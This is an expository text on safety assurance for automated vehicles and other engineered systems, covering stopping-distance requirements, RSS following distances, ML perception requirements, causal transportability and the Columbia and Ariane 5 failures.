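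The virtual tools must pass a credibility assessment. Under the European Union's 2022 rules for approving automated driving systems, for example, the assessment covers five properties of a virtual toolchain (the models and software behind the simulated tests): capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for purpose. The manufacturer must document the data it used to validate the models, show that these data cover what the toolchain simulates, and describe how it fitted the parameters. Such an assessment, like one under ASME V&V 40 for medical devices, covers a tool's credibility for a particular use.

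It is doubtful how far simulation can replace driving. Betschinske and colleagues consider the available models of sensors, surroundings and vehicles too inaccurate for complete virtual testing. Manufacturers already replay recorded sensor data through new software, which works if they have validated the replay and only the software has changed. If they move a camera, the old recordings no longer match what it would capture from its new position.

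### When the events are too rare to count

One possible objection is that all of this evidence misses the events that matter most. If serious collisions are too rare to count, nobody can ground the probabilities in a model of them. Counting is even harder in aviation, where Putze and colleagues cite a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Demonstrating that limit with 95% confidence by failure-free operation alone would take three billion hours.

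One reply is to study near misses, which are more common. Extreme value theory provides distributions for the largest or smallest values in a set of measurements, such as the smallest gaps between a vehicle and a pedestrian. Suppose that in 100,000 km the shuttle comes within 3 metres of a pedestrian 100 times, within 2 metres ten times and within 1 metre once. The count falls by a factor of ten with each metre closer. If this pattern holds down to a distance of zero, the shuttle will touch a pedestrian about once per million km, although it has not yet done so.

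Betschinske and colleagues report that researchers applied such methods to everyday driving data and obtained collision estimates consistent with traffic statistics, using much less driving than the zero-collision test needs. The estimates depended strongly on how the researchers measured closeness. The extrapolation also assumes that near misses and collisions come from the same process. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a van two metres ahead may be hit without any near misses beforehand. The 100 close passes would then contain no information about this hazard.

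Redundant design can also reduce the testing needed. Suppose a vehicle misses a pedestrian only if both of its sensors do, and each sensor misses at most one in 1,000. If the misses are independent, the vehicle misses at most one in a million. Showing this directly would take three million encounters without a miss, but testing each sensor separately takes only about 3,700.

As in a fault tree, both the result and the reduction in testing depend on the sensors failing independently. If a shared software fault blinds both sensors in one encounter out of 10,000, then 3,700 test encounters have only a 31% chance of including it. To rule out such faults by testing alone, the team would again need the three million encounters. Evidence for independence has to come from the design, for example from sensors that work on different physical principles and share neither power nor software. Betschinske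 and colleagues add that a fully independent second channel for a function as complex as automatic emergency braking is usually too expensive.

The objection therefore holds for probabilities that a team tries to estimate from rare collisions. It is weaker against the rest of the model, because the team can measure friction, brake delay and sensor range on any working day. The team can sometimes remove a rare probability from the argument. With a limit of 45 km/h in rain, the shuttle stops within 30 metres on every surface with a friction coefficient of at least 0.4, so the claim no longer depends on how often the shuttle meets the most slippery of these surfaces. The claim still depends on the controller always applying the limit and on friction never falling below 0.4, which the November reading has already disproved.

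## Deriving a requirement that can be tested

The shuttle's operator would like to run at 50 km/h in rain instead of 45, and asks the team which sensors to buy. The supplier needs a figure that a test crew can check, because a request for "better sensors" is too vague to act on. The team has to derive that figure from the hazard. Otherwise, the supplier could deliver sensors that meet the order and the shuttle could still hit somebody.

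### From the hazard to a detection range

The hazard is that the shuttle hits a pedestrian standing in its lane. In the team's causal model, rain contributes to it along two paths, through the stopping distance and through the sensors' range. Both are blocked if the shuttle always registers the pedestrian before it comes within its own stopping distance. With the reaction time as a variable, that distance is:

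distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × friction × g)

Speed is in metres per second, and g is 9.81 m/s². With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, three round friction values give these results:

| Road | Friction | Stopping distance from 50 km/h | Highest speed for a 27 m stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good dry asphalt | 0.8 | 19 m | 61 km/h |
| Typical wet road | 0.5 | 27 m | 50 km/h |
| Ice | 0.1 | 105 m | 24 km/h |

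On a typical wet road, the sensors need a range of 27 metres. With the same range on ice, the shuttle could travel at only about 24 km/h.

The 27 metres include no margin, and some wet roads are more slippery than the typical one. The crew's lowest friction reading on wet asphalt without leaves was 0.4, which adds 4.9 metres. If the reaction time can also reach 0.7 seconds, that adds another 2.8 metres, for a total of 34.3, which the team rounds up to 35.

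A fixed percentage would be a poor margin, because errors in friction matter much more on slippery roads. If the real friction coefficient is 0.7 instead of 0.8, the shuttle needs less than 2 extra metres to stop, but if it is 0.1 instead of 0.2, the shuttle needs 49 extra metres.

The team can now write: "In rain, at speeds up to 50 km/h, the sensors shall register a pedestrian standing in the lane at a distance of at least 35 metres." It attaches three assumptions: friction is at least 0.4, which excludes ice and wet leaves; the reaction time is at most 0.7 seconds; and nothing blocks the view. The present sensors reach only 30 metres, so the operator has to buy new ones or keep the 45 km/h limit. At 45 km/h the shuttle stops within 29 metres, even with the longer reaction time.

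Actual rules for automated vehicles take the same form. A clause in Law Insider's *Forward detection range Sample Clauses* requires a detection range of at least 46 metres for a maximum speed of 60 km/h. It uses a deceleration of 5 m/s² to set the ranges for higher speeds. At that deceleration, a vehicle brakes from 60 km/h in about 28 metres, which leaves 1.1 seconds to react. With a friction coefficient of 0.4, it would have 0.6 seconds. According to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, a UN group working on higher speeds for automated lane keeping considered detection ranges and ways to adapt speed when braking or detection is impaired.

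### Defective requirements

A derived requirement is defective if nobody can measure whether a system meets it, if it depends on an undocumented assumption, or if a system can pass the tests while the hazard remains. Reviewers can easily notice the first defect, but the other two are harder to see.

The 35-metre requirement still assumes, among other things, that the road is level and that the shuttle holds a constant speed until it brakes. On a 5% downhill slope, the shuttle needs 38 metres to stop because gravity works against the brakes. On a 10% downhill slope with a friction coefficient of 0.1, gravity cancels the braking force and the shuttle never stops. If the shuttle is accelerating at 1 m/s² when the pedestrian appears and keeps doing so during the reaction time, it needs 37 metres on a level road.

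The formula also assumes that the brakes can use all the available friction. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* cites a minimum braking performance of 5 m/s² for buses and lorries. A shuttle that just met this minimum would need 26 metres to stop on good dry asphalt, instead of 19. On the wet road, its stopping distance would not change, because friction limits braking more than the weak brakes do.

These assumptions do little harm once the team has stated them. The team can look up the slopes on a map and forbid the controller from accelerating in certain situations. If nobody states them, the crew will probably test on a level track at constant speed, where the assumptions all happen to be true.

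A system can also pass because the test and the hazard involve different events. Suppose the new sensors register a pedestrian at 36 metres, which meets the requirement. But the controller waits for half a second of continuous detections before reacting, to avoid braking for raindrops. By then the pedestrian is 29 metres away and the shuttle needs 34 to stop. The sensor supplier took "register" to mean the first detection, but the team's calculation required the distance at which the controller accepts the detection.

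### Assumptions about other road users

The shuttle's formula treats the obstacle as stationary. A vehicle that follows another also needs an assumption about how hard the one in front will brake. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, built such assumptions into Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model of careful driving that they developed at the company Mobileye. For a rear car at speed v_r and a front car at speed v_f, the minimum safe distance is:

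d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

If the result is negative, the minimum is zero. The rear car's response time is ρ, and a is its maximum acceleration during that time. After that, it brakes at a rate of at least b_min, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most b_max. This becomes the shuttle's formula if the front car is stationary, the rear car does not accelerate, and b_min is friction × g.

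Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a rear car that follows their rules never hits the car in front. The distance must become unsafe before any collision. The rear car then has ρ seconds to respond, after which it brakes by at least b_min until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. The formula ensures that it does not reach the front car in the meantime. The same argument applies whenever the distance becomes unsafe again.

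The proof fails if the front car brakes harder than b_max. Suppose both cars are doing 50 km/h, the rear car responds in 0.5 seconds without accelerating, b_min is 4 m/s² and b_max is 8 m/s². The safe distance is then 19 metres. If the front car brakes at 10 m/s², the rear car needs a gap of more than 21 metres, so it hits the front car. A higher b_max makes such a collision less likely but requires larger gaps between cars. At the extreme, every driver has to treat the car ahead as if it were standing still, which here means a gap of 31 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose these values, and accept that they may differ for wet roads, ice and snow.

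In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) calculated how road conditions change the safe following distance. At 90 km/h, behind a car that may brake at up to 1 g, the safe distance is about 40 metres if the following car can brake at 0.6 g or more. If ice limits it to 0.05 g, the distance is 695 metres. Keeping that distance on a summer day would be impractical, so a single worst case can't be used for all conditions. They also object to choosing a milder "worst" value that is only probably true, because this hides the problem. The same objection applies to the shuttle team's 0.4, which is only the lowest value the crew happened to measure.

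Koopman and colleagues suggest splitting the operating domain into small regions, such as flat dry road and icy hills, each with fixed bounds and its own proof. This makes the proofs simpler, but the vehicle may still pick the wrong region. A shuttle that mistakes ice for a wet road would still drive too fast. Koopman and colleagues leave the mathematics of switching between regions to future work.

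The standards body IEEE has tried to settle which assumptions a safety model must state. For common driving situations, its standard IEEE 2846 lists the properties of other road users that need a limit. According to the working group's overview, IEEE (2022), these include how hard a vehicle in front brakes and, for a pedestrian crossing the road, walking speed, how quickly the person changes direction and how long they take to respond. Behaviour counts as reasonably foreseeable if it is "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

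The overview gives these limits as symbols, such as v ≤ v_max, so someone still has to supply the numbers. The group found only two in existing regulations, one of them a German rule that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². For pedestrians, it collected measurements from the literature. Walkers in a laboratory reached 1.8 m/s and joggers reached 4.0 m/s. One figure for a running jaywalker is 12.4 m/s, which is about the top speed of the fastest sprinter on record.

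On the most slippery wet asphalt, the shuttle takes 4.2 seconds to stop from 50 km/h. In that time, a walker covers under 8 metres and a jogger covers 17. If the team extended its claim to people who step into the lane, the chosen limit on pedestrian speed would determine how much of the pavement the sensors have to watch and how often the shuttle brakes for people who are only passing.

### Down to the perception component

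IEEE 2846 does not cover errors in perception and, according to the working group's web page (IEEE, *WG*), does not guarantee the safety of the overall system. The shuttle team therefore has to use the 35-metre figure to derive a requirement for the software that finds pedestrians in camera images. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) point out that safety cases for automated driving express safety requirements for the whole system, while proposals for learned components concern the component's own performance. They offer a template for the missing argument that connects the two.

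Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, writes a component's requirement as an assume-guarantee contract, with assumptions A about each input i and a guarantee G about the output of the system M:

A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

Nobody can prove this for every possible camera image, so the requirement also needs a tolerable failure rate and a level of confidence. For the shuttle it might read:

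- **Guarantee:** the component reports a pedestrian standing in the lane, and keeps reporting them, from a distance of at least 35 metres.
- **Target:** it fails to do so in at most one encounter in 200,000. This is half of what the safety claim allows, and the other half is for the brakes and the controller.
- **Assumptions:** the pedestrian is at least a metre tall and in full view, the lens is clean, and the rain is no heavier than the declared context permits.
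- **Confidence:** 95%, which by testing alone would take about 600,000 encounters without a failure.

Developers of such components usually measure recall per image, which may not show whether a component meets the requirement. Suppose the camera takes 20 images a second and can first make out a pedestrian at 45 metres. The component gets 14 images before the distance falls to 35 metres. If it misses one image in a hundred at random, it will practically never miss all 14. But if it misses every image of one pedestrian in a hundred, perhaps those in dark raincoats, its recall is still 99%, yet it fails in one encounter in a hundred, which is 2,000 times the target.

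Burton adds that a measured failure rate is only a proxy, because it treats every test input as equally likely. A causal model can help the team choose inputs. In *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning*, Heyn, Mao and colleagues (2025) propose a workflow for deriving data requirements from such a model. If rain and dark clothing both reduce contrast, the team should ask for images that combine them at 35 metres and beyond.

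### The York lane-detection study

Published examples of the whole chain are rare. Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, worked one through at the University of York for a car that keeps itself in the middle of its lane on a US highway. The car is 1.8 metres wide, the lane is 3.7, and the speed is 31 m/s, or 112 km/h. A learned model finds the lane markings in camera images, and other software calculates the car's sideways position from them. The main requirements are:

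| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Whole system | The car stays within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | The error in sideways position does not exceed 0.66 m for more than 143 images in a row |
| Learned model | Accuracy of at least 0.889, recall above 0.910, precision above 0.995, average squared error below 0.66 m |

The limit of 143 images reflects the purpose of the system requirement, because a single wrong image does not steer the car out of its lane but a long run of them can. The study's figures imply 100 images a second, so the car travels 44 metres during a run of 143.

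Accuracy is an average, so it does not determine the length of runs of consecutive errors. If errors in successive images were independent, a model that was wrong in 86% of images would still have less than a 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ chance of getting a given 143 images all wrong. But if a worn marking causes the same error every time, even a very accurate model will fail wherever the marking is worn. Shahbeigi and colleagues therefore require developers to eliminate reproducible failures, and they assume that the remaining errors tend to persist from one image to the next. On that assumption, they calculate a minimum accuracy of 0.973.

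However, they adopt a requirement of 0.889, which permits four times as many errors as the stricter figure. They say they balanced that figure against protection elsewhere in the system and the results of offline validation, but they don't show how much each contributes. They also derive the limits for recall and precision from the stricter error rate, so the figures in the bottom row of the table come from two different assumptions about how many errors the system can tolerate.

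The limit on squared error departs further from the original purpose. The perception requirement sets 0.66 metres as the largest error that may persist, but the model requirement uses the same number to limit an average of squared errors, which should be in square metres. A model that placed both lane markings 0.8 metres too far to the left in every image would have an average squared error of 0.64 and would pass. The calculated position would then always be wrong by 0.8 metres, which breaks the perception requirement after 143 images.

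The exercise is still useful because the study justifies every step, which lets readers find the substitutions. Without the chain, 0.889 would look like any other accuracy target. Shahbeigi and colleagues also tie each set of requirements to a part of the operating domain, such as sunny weather, and add parts until they cover the whole domain, so a model can't make up for bad results in rain with good results in sun. Zou and colleagues also aim to propagate requirements systematically, in structural causal world models, which could make such a chain easier to check by machine.

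### Hydrogen trains

In other sectors, hazards can be hard to identify because nobody has much experience of the technology. *Structural causal modeling and STPA for the risk analysis* (Riccardi, Compare and colleagues, 2025) studies hydrogen trains planned for the line from Brescia to Edolo in northern Italy. It starts with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for identifying how inadequate control could cause accidents, even when no component fails. Analysts list the system's control actions and ask whether each could be dangerous if omitted, performed, performed at the wrong time, or stopped too soon or too late.

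One of these actions is to open a valve that vents hydrogen when the pressure gets too high. If the valve opens in a tunnel, the gas may collect there, and hydrogen burns at any concentration in air between 4% and about 74%. But a requirement that simply forbade venting in tunnels would create a different risk, because the pressure can damage the equipment if the valve stays shut.

STPA identifies such conflicts but provides no numbers. Riccardi and colleagues therefore built a structural causal model of the distance from the leak at which the hydrogen concentration falls below 4%. Engineers can measure or simulate this distance. Its causes include the speed of the escaping gas, air movement, turbulence and the free space around the leak. Some of the model's functions come from physics, some from experts and some from fluid simulations.

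They then calculated how strong an omitted common cause would have to be to change the estimated effect of turbulence. A variable about as strong as the free space or the gas speed would have been enough, so they asked the experts whether there might be one. The experts suggested humidity, which had not come up in the STPA. Including it raised the estimate from 1.13 to 1.21. The confidence intervals overlap, so the evidence is weak, but the experts agreed to include humidity in later simulations.

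The model also shows why tunnels need separate treatment. With an ignition source half a metre from the leak, the probability of a fire in the open air is 0.05. Riccardi and colleagues found that a release that caused no fire in the open would have had a 0.09 probability of causing one in a tunnel with the ceiling half a metre away. A requirement for tunnels has to cover every release, including those that would also have caught fire in the open. If a low ceiling never helps the gas to disperse, the probability of a tunnel fire across all releases is about 0.14.

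An engineer might then require that no ignition source lie within a certain distance of the vent. The study does not set that distance. The trains were still only designs, and Riccardi and colleagues describe their causal model as a coarse one that prepares for detailed simulation.

### Showing that the requirement is enough

A coarse model can be enough to derive a requirement, because it only has to contain the path to harm that the requirement blocks. To show that meeting the requirement is enough to prevent the harm, engineers need a stronger model that contains every other path to the same harm in the declared context. According to *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi Roudposhti and Hawkins, 2025), one condition for using learned components safely is that developers must be able to specify the requirements and demonstrate that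 they are sufficient and valid.

The RSS formula, which compares where the two cars come to rest, illustrates the difference. Suppose both cars are doing 50 km/h, the front car can brake at only 3 m/s², and the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² after a response time of one second. The rear car's total stopping distance is 6 metres shorter, so the formula gives a safe distance of zero. But the front car is already slowing during that second, and the gap shrinks by 2.4 metres before the rear car has matched its speed. If the cars start one metre apart, they collide, even though the formula counts that gap as safe.

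The original proof assumed that the front car's maximum braking is harder than the rear car's guaranteed braking, so it did not cover this case. Koopman and colleagues found the gap when they modelled the whole braking process, and added a second formula. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) goes further and models RSS as a system of control choices and continuous motion, in which the theorem prover KeYmaera X can prove that no collisions occur. The paper's method also generates code for driving simulations and monitors that check whether the simulated cars move as the proof assumes. Counterexamples from the simulation are then fed back into the formal model.

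The six equations were enough to derive the 35 metres for the shuttle. The team cannot use them to show that 35 metres is enough for pedestrians in general, because they don't include parked vans. If the team adds vans to the model and extends the claim to people who step out from behind them, a verification program will find a collision with someone who appears ten metres ahead, whatever the sensor range. The team then also needs a speed limit, which it can calculate with the same formula. With a friction coefficient of 0.4 and a reaction time of 0.7 seconds, the shuttle can stop within ten metres only if it is travelling at about 23 km/h or less, so that is its speed limit past parked vans in the rain.

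## Why a model can suffice in one context and fail in another

The team calculated the speed limit for passing parked vans from friction values and reaction times its crew had measured for one town. If the operator moves the shuttle to another town, the formula stays the same, but the reasons for trusting its result may no longer apply.

Developers choose the declared context, but the validity envelope, including the actions and time horizon it covers, depends on evidence. The operator can add night driving to the declared context by editing one line, but the crew must measure the sensors' range at night before adding it to the envelope.

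The model supports the claim only if the envelope covers the whole declared context. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) makes a related distinction between a model's limits, within which it produces results at all, and its domain of validation, where those results compare well with reality. The shuttle's six equations produce a stopping distance for a friction coefficient of 0.02 as well as for 0.4, so a plausible number doesn't show that the model is still inside its envelope. *Reusing Model Validation Methods for the Continuous Validation of Digital Twins* (2025) quotes a Society for Computer Simulation definition that also requires a model to be satisfactorily accurate only "within its domain of applicability".

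An action can also fall outside the envelope, even on a road the crew has tested thoroughly. The crew measured braking in a straight line. If a new controller swerves while braking, and the swerve uses 0.3 out of the available friction coefficient of 0.4, only about 0.26 remains for braking, because the two forces act at right angles. The shuttle then needs about 36 metres to stop from 45 km/h, instead of 26.

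The time horizon matters most for models that predict ahead from recent measurements. *Modeling and Simulation Based Engineering in the Context of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) discusses a spacecraft's digital twin, a model that operators keep in step with the real craft by feeding it telemetry. The delay in the telemetry must not exceed the period over which the twin can validly extrapolate. If the predicted temperature of a tank drifts from the real one by 0.1 °C a minute, and the operators can accept an error of 2 °C, they can rely on the twin for 20 minutes without new data. If the craft then loses contact for 40 minutes behind the Moon, the error exceeds the limit halfway through, even if nothing unusual happens on board. *AI Simulation by Digital Twins* (2025), a survey of projects that use such twins to train or test AI, found that these projects currently give little attention to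 whether their results carry over to the real world.

### What can change between two towns

Suppose the operator moves the shuttle to a hilly seaside town and keeps the 45 km/h limit and the old sensors, which reach 30 metres in rain. The seafront has polished cobbles with a wet friction coefficient of 0.3, which is below the tested range. The shuttle needs 33 metres to stop there, which is more than the sensor range. It needs almost the same distance on a street with ordinary asphalt and a 10% downhill slope. The model needs only a new friction value to account for the cobbles, but the hill requires a new variable, slope, which the team could safely ignore while the route was flat.

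A mechanism can also change while the variables stay the same. If a software update makes the controller wait for two seconds of steady rain before it slows the shuttle down, the shuttle travels 28 metres at 50 km/h during that wait, and the model's function for speed is wrong.

Familiar conditions may also combine in a new way. The crew has tested the sensors in rain at noon and in low sun on a dry road, but not in low sun on a wet road. On the seafront, low sun after a shower glares off the wet stones. If the glare cuts the sensors' range to 20 metres, the shuttle will hit the pedestrian.

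People may also respond differently. On the seafront, impatient drivers might overtake the shuttle and pull in ten metres ahead of it. The town's old traffic records can't show this because they predate the shuttle. The team could learn something from a trial with another slow vehicle of the same size, but not how people will behave once they are used to the shuttle.

### When causal knowledge carries over

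The team does not have to start from scratch in every town, since gravity and the shuttle's brakes are the same on the seafront. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when a causal effect measured in one place can be applied in another, a property they call transportability. They complain that researchers mostly list threats to such transfers and rarely state the assumptions that would permit them.

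The method in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) begins with a causal graph, on which the engineer marks every variable whose mechanism may differ between the two places. Leaving a variable unmarked assumes that its mechanism is the same in both, and a reviewer can dispute that assumption. The paper describes the task as deciding whether the commonalities between the places override the differences.

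The vehicle that always holds 50 km/h had 1 collision per million km in clear air and 20 in fog, or 2.9 overall when fog covered 10% of the distance. Suppose the manufacturer now sells it in a region where fog covers 40%, and nothing else differs. With an asterisk for the new region, the calculation is:

E*[Y | do(X = 50)] = Σ_z E[Y | do(X = 50), Z = z] × P*(Z = z) = 1 × 0.6 + 20 × 0.4 = 8.6

The collision rates come from the old region and the share of fog from the new region's weather records, so the manufacturer can estimate the new region's overall rate without waiting for collisions there. A claim of at most 3 collisions per million km is true in the first region and false in the second, though the model is equally good in both. The claim holds as long as no more than about 10.5% of the distance is driven in fog, and the manufacturer could write that limit into the declared context.

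*The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) gives the general rule that an effect is transportable if we can rewrite it so that the differences between the places appear only in quantities we can estimate from observation, without experiments. Here that quantity is the share of fog.

The same paper includes a case in which only the link between a recorded variable and an unrecorded one differs. Suppose the new region has as much fog as the old one, but its weather stations report fog when visibility drops below 1,000 metres, while the old region's stations used a threshold of 200 metres. Fog is then recorded on 40% of the distance, and reweighting gives 8.6, but the correct figure is still 2.9. Whether to reweight depends on why the records differ, which an engineer can't learn from the records themselves.

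If it snows in the new region, the formula has no snow term to reweight. With 85% clear air, 10% fog and 5% snow, the overall rate is 0.85 + 2 + 0.05s, where s is the unknown rate in snow. The claim is true only if s is at most 3, which would make 50 km/h far safer in snow than in fog. Leaving out snow and scaling the other two shares up to 100% would give exactly 3.0, so the claim would appear to hold, but this calculation assumes that the rate in snow equals the weighted average of the rates in clear air and fog.

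When an exact transfer fails, bounds may still be possible, and *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) presents an algorithm that computes them. Where no source of data helps, the algorithm keeps the trivial bounds, which for a probability are 0 and 1. Those are too wide for most safety claims. If 5% of the shuttle's encounters happen in snow and the only upper bound on the collision probability there is 1, the upper bound on the overall collision probability is at least 5%, which is 5,000 times the permitted 1 in 100,000.

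A transfer can fail even if the mechanism that produces collisions is identical in both places. If the rate of 20 comes mostly from people who drove in thin fog, it will be too low for a region with thick fog. *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (2025) shows that hidden common causes, such as unrecorded fog density, can make a transfer impossible even in a very simple model.

*Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, 2026) also derives bounds for effects that cannot be transferred exactly, and guarantees for places nobody has studied. The method keeps the classical assumption that both places share the same variables, graph and interventions and differ only at known mechanisms. It then lets the mechanisms and the environment vary within limits. Somebody still has to justify those limits, which for snow requires measurements taken in snow.

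### Foam on the space shuttle

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia lifted off, a piece of insulating foam came off its fuel tank and struck the left wing. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers had to judge whether the damage would let hot gas into the wing during re-entry. They used Crater, an equation that estimates how deeply a projectile penetrates the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles.

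According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, tests had validated Crater for projectiles of up to 3 cubic inches, slightly larger than a golf ball. The Board's best estimate of the foam's volume was 1,200 cubic inches, or about 20 litres. Nobody had tested anything that large because nobody believed it could hit the shuttle. The foam's density, speed and ratio of length to diameter were within Crater's limits, but its diameter was 6 inches and the limit was 2. In Crater's equation, tripling a projectile's diameter while keeping its proportions the same triples the predicted depth, but no test had shown whether this was true of tiles hit by projectiles more than 2 inches in diameter.

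Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick. The engineers discounted this result because the equation had overestimated the depth of the holes in the calibration tests, which led them to regard it as conservative. The equation also left out the dense lower layer of each tile, which is much stronger than the rest. They concluded that the foam had not gone through the tiles.

The first reason assumes that the equation's errors keep the same direction at 400 times the tested volume, but a model that is conservative within its validated limits is not necessarily conservative outside them. The second reason at least concerns a real property of the tile. The Board judged that Crater's precision is unknown outside its validated limits.

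A slide by Boeing (2003), whose engineers ran the analysis, weakens the first reason. After an earlier flight, technicians had found a mark half an inch deep, possibly made by a piece of foam of similar size. For the estimated conditions of that impact, the slide gives a predicted depth of 0.53 inches, only slightly more than the measured depth. An impact angle two degrees steeper raises the prediction to 1.6 inches. This is a single case with estimated inputs, but it was the closest one to the foam strike on Columbia.

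The foam had hit the wing's leading edge, which was made of reinforced carbon-carbon, not tiles. For that material, the analysts had an algorithm calibrated on small pieces of ice. It indicated penetration at angles above 15 degrees, and in one of their scenarios the foam struck at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, they judged that it would not penetrate. On 1 February, hot gas entered through a hole in the leading edge and Columbia broke up, killing all seven people on board. The accident therefore did not test Crater's prediction for the tiles. But in both calculations, the engineers had set aside an alarming result on the basis of a judgement that went beyond their tests.

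NASA responded by issuing a standard for models and simulations in July 2008. *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations* (Blattnig, Luckring and colleagues) traces several of the standard's requirements to the Crater case. Developers must document the limits within which a model's results are acceptable. Users must either stay within these limits or attach a warning that explains which limit they may have exceeded, by how much, and how this affects the results. Reports to decision makers must include these warnings and either an estimate of the uncertainty or a statement that there is no estimate. In the 2024 version, NASA also requires that each proposed use be compared with the uses the model's developers have permitted. A draft NASA handbook (2026) adds an appendix on how to state those permitted uses.

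Engineers may still extrapolate under the standard, and during a mission they may have no other option. A warning alone might not have changed the decision about Columbia, because Boeing's slides already described the impact as "significantly outside of test database" and gave the volumes. The slides did not include an assessment of the consequences, which is the last part of what the standard now requires. If nobody knows the size or direction of a model's error, engineers cannot rule out a burn-through from the model's results or from its record of overpredicting small impacts. The Board also found that the analysts never fully presented their assumptions and uncertainties to the mission's managers.

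### Reused software on Ariane 5

Crater's users knew they had exceeded a limit, but nobody had made the relevant limit explicit for the European rocket Ariane 5. The rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to navigation software that was practically the same as on Ariane 4.

The software converted a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On Ariane 5 the value grew too large, and the resulting error shut down the navigation unit. The backup unit ran the same software and had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then treated diagnostic data from the failed unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

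The developers had identified seven variables that could cause such an error. To limit the computer's workload, they protected only four, reasoning that the other three were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. Ariane 4's trajectory kept the value within range, but the Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the reasoning. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. If the value grew in proportion, it could have peaked at a quarter of the limit on Ariane 4 and still have exceeded the limit on Ariane 5. Ariane 4's many successful flights were evidence only for trajectories like its own.

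This part of the software had no use after lift-off on Ariane 5. It allowed a quick restart of an interrupted countdown on Ariane 4, and the developers kept it so that both rockets would have common software. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it. Engineers simulated the whole flight with software models in place of the real navigation units. Investigators later reproduced the failure by running the real software with the actual trajectory.

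The Board recommended including trajectory data in specifications and tests. It also asked the project to identify every implicit assumption in the flight software about the values it receives, and to check these assumptions against the restrictions on the equipment's use. These steps put the envelope and the declared context in writing so that they can be compared.

### Lane markings in rain and on bends

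In both accidents, a single quantity was far outside its range, but on roads a combination of ordinary values can cause trouble. Ghaderi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction of road, traffic and environment in the operational design domain*, studied a lane-support system, which uses a camera to find the lane markings and help the driver stay between them. They recorded how well a Mobileye 6.0 device detected the markings on 9,351 sections of two-lane rural road, in six combinations of light and weather. The sections varied widely in bends, lane widths and paint.

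Ghaderi and colleagues' best predictive model classified detection quality correctly in 81% of cases. Rain, darkness, narrow lanes, sharp bends and low retroreflectivity (how much of a headlight's beam the markings send back towards the vehicle) contributed to critical conditions. Because a model can predict well without identifying causes, they added double machine learning. This method predicts both the condition of interest and the detection quality from the other recorded variables, then examines how the errors in the two predictions are related. After this adjustment, brighter markings, wider lanes and higher speeds were associated with better detection, while rain, darkness and sharper bends were associated with worse detection.

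The speed result does not establish that a driver can improve detection by speeding up. People may simply drive faster on well-kept roads, and the method can adjust only for recorded differences.

Detection mostly changed from poor to good as the markings' retroreflectivity rose from 120 to 150 millicandelas per square metre per lux, so a road authority could repaint markings before they fall below 150. But this transition was less clear in rain and on sharp bends. If a manufacturer listed "markings above 150", "rain" and "bends" as separate entries in the declared context, the context would include combinations for which there is little evidence that 150 is enough. Even new paint may not be enough there, so the manufacturer would have to test those combinations or exclude them. A safety claim would also need evidence linking the quality score to how often vehicles leave their lane.

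### Environments that no list can cover

Ten conditions with three levels each give 59,049 combinations, and the ten are only those that somebody thought of. One could therefore object that an open environment has no boundary that a list of conditions could describe, and that no envelope can be shown to cover it. This objection is hard to dispute for a town, and harder still for a general-purpose AI system that people can ask about anything.

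Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that without a defined operating envelope, evaluating the risks of such systems is "intractable" because they have so many applications. Khlaaf's answer is to give them an operational design domain, like a driverless car's, with five categories:

- the application, such as law or human health
- the people involved, from users to those whose data the developers collected
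- the part of the system or interface through which harm could arise
- protected characteristics, such as age or disability
- assets, such as data and money

Developers would then assess the risks separately for each intended use. Khlaaf compares this to aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design and have no procedure for approving vehicles in general.

A hospital might, for example, use a language model only to summarise discharge letters, with a doctor checking each summary. It can take a sample of letters and count the errors in the summaries and how many of them the doctors catch. It could not do this for "human health" as a whole. But Khlaaf's categories mostly name topics, without measurable boundaries like a visibility of 30 metres, and the paper does not cover the likelihood of each hazard. A developer who fills in all five categories has a declared context but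 still needs the evidence for a validity envelope.

Narrowing the context also limits when the shuttle can run. If it is not allowed to run in fog, in snow or on fallen leaves, it may run on few days in November, and its passengers will travel some other way, which may be more dangerous.

The team can instead widen the context in stages, starting with dry daylight and adding rain, then dusk. A year without collisions on dry days is no evidence about rain, so the team has to gather evidence for each new stage from track tests or trips with a safety driver who can brake. When the team adds dusk, it also has to test dusk in rain. Staging is especially useful for learning how people respond to the shuttle, since the team can observe that only once the shuttle is on the road.

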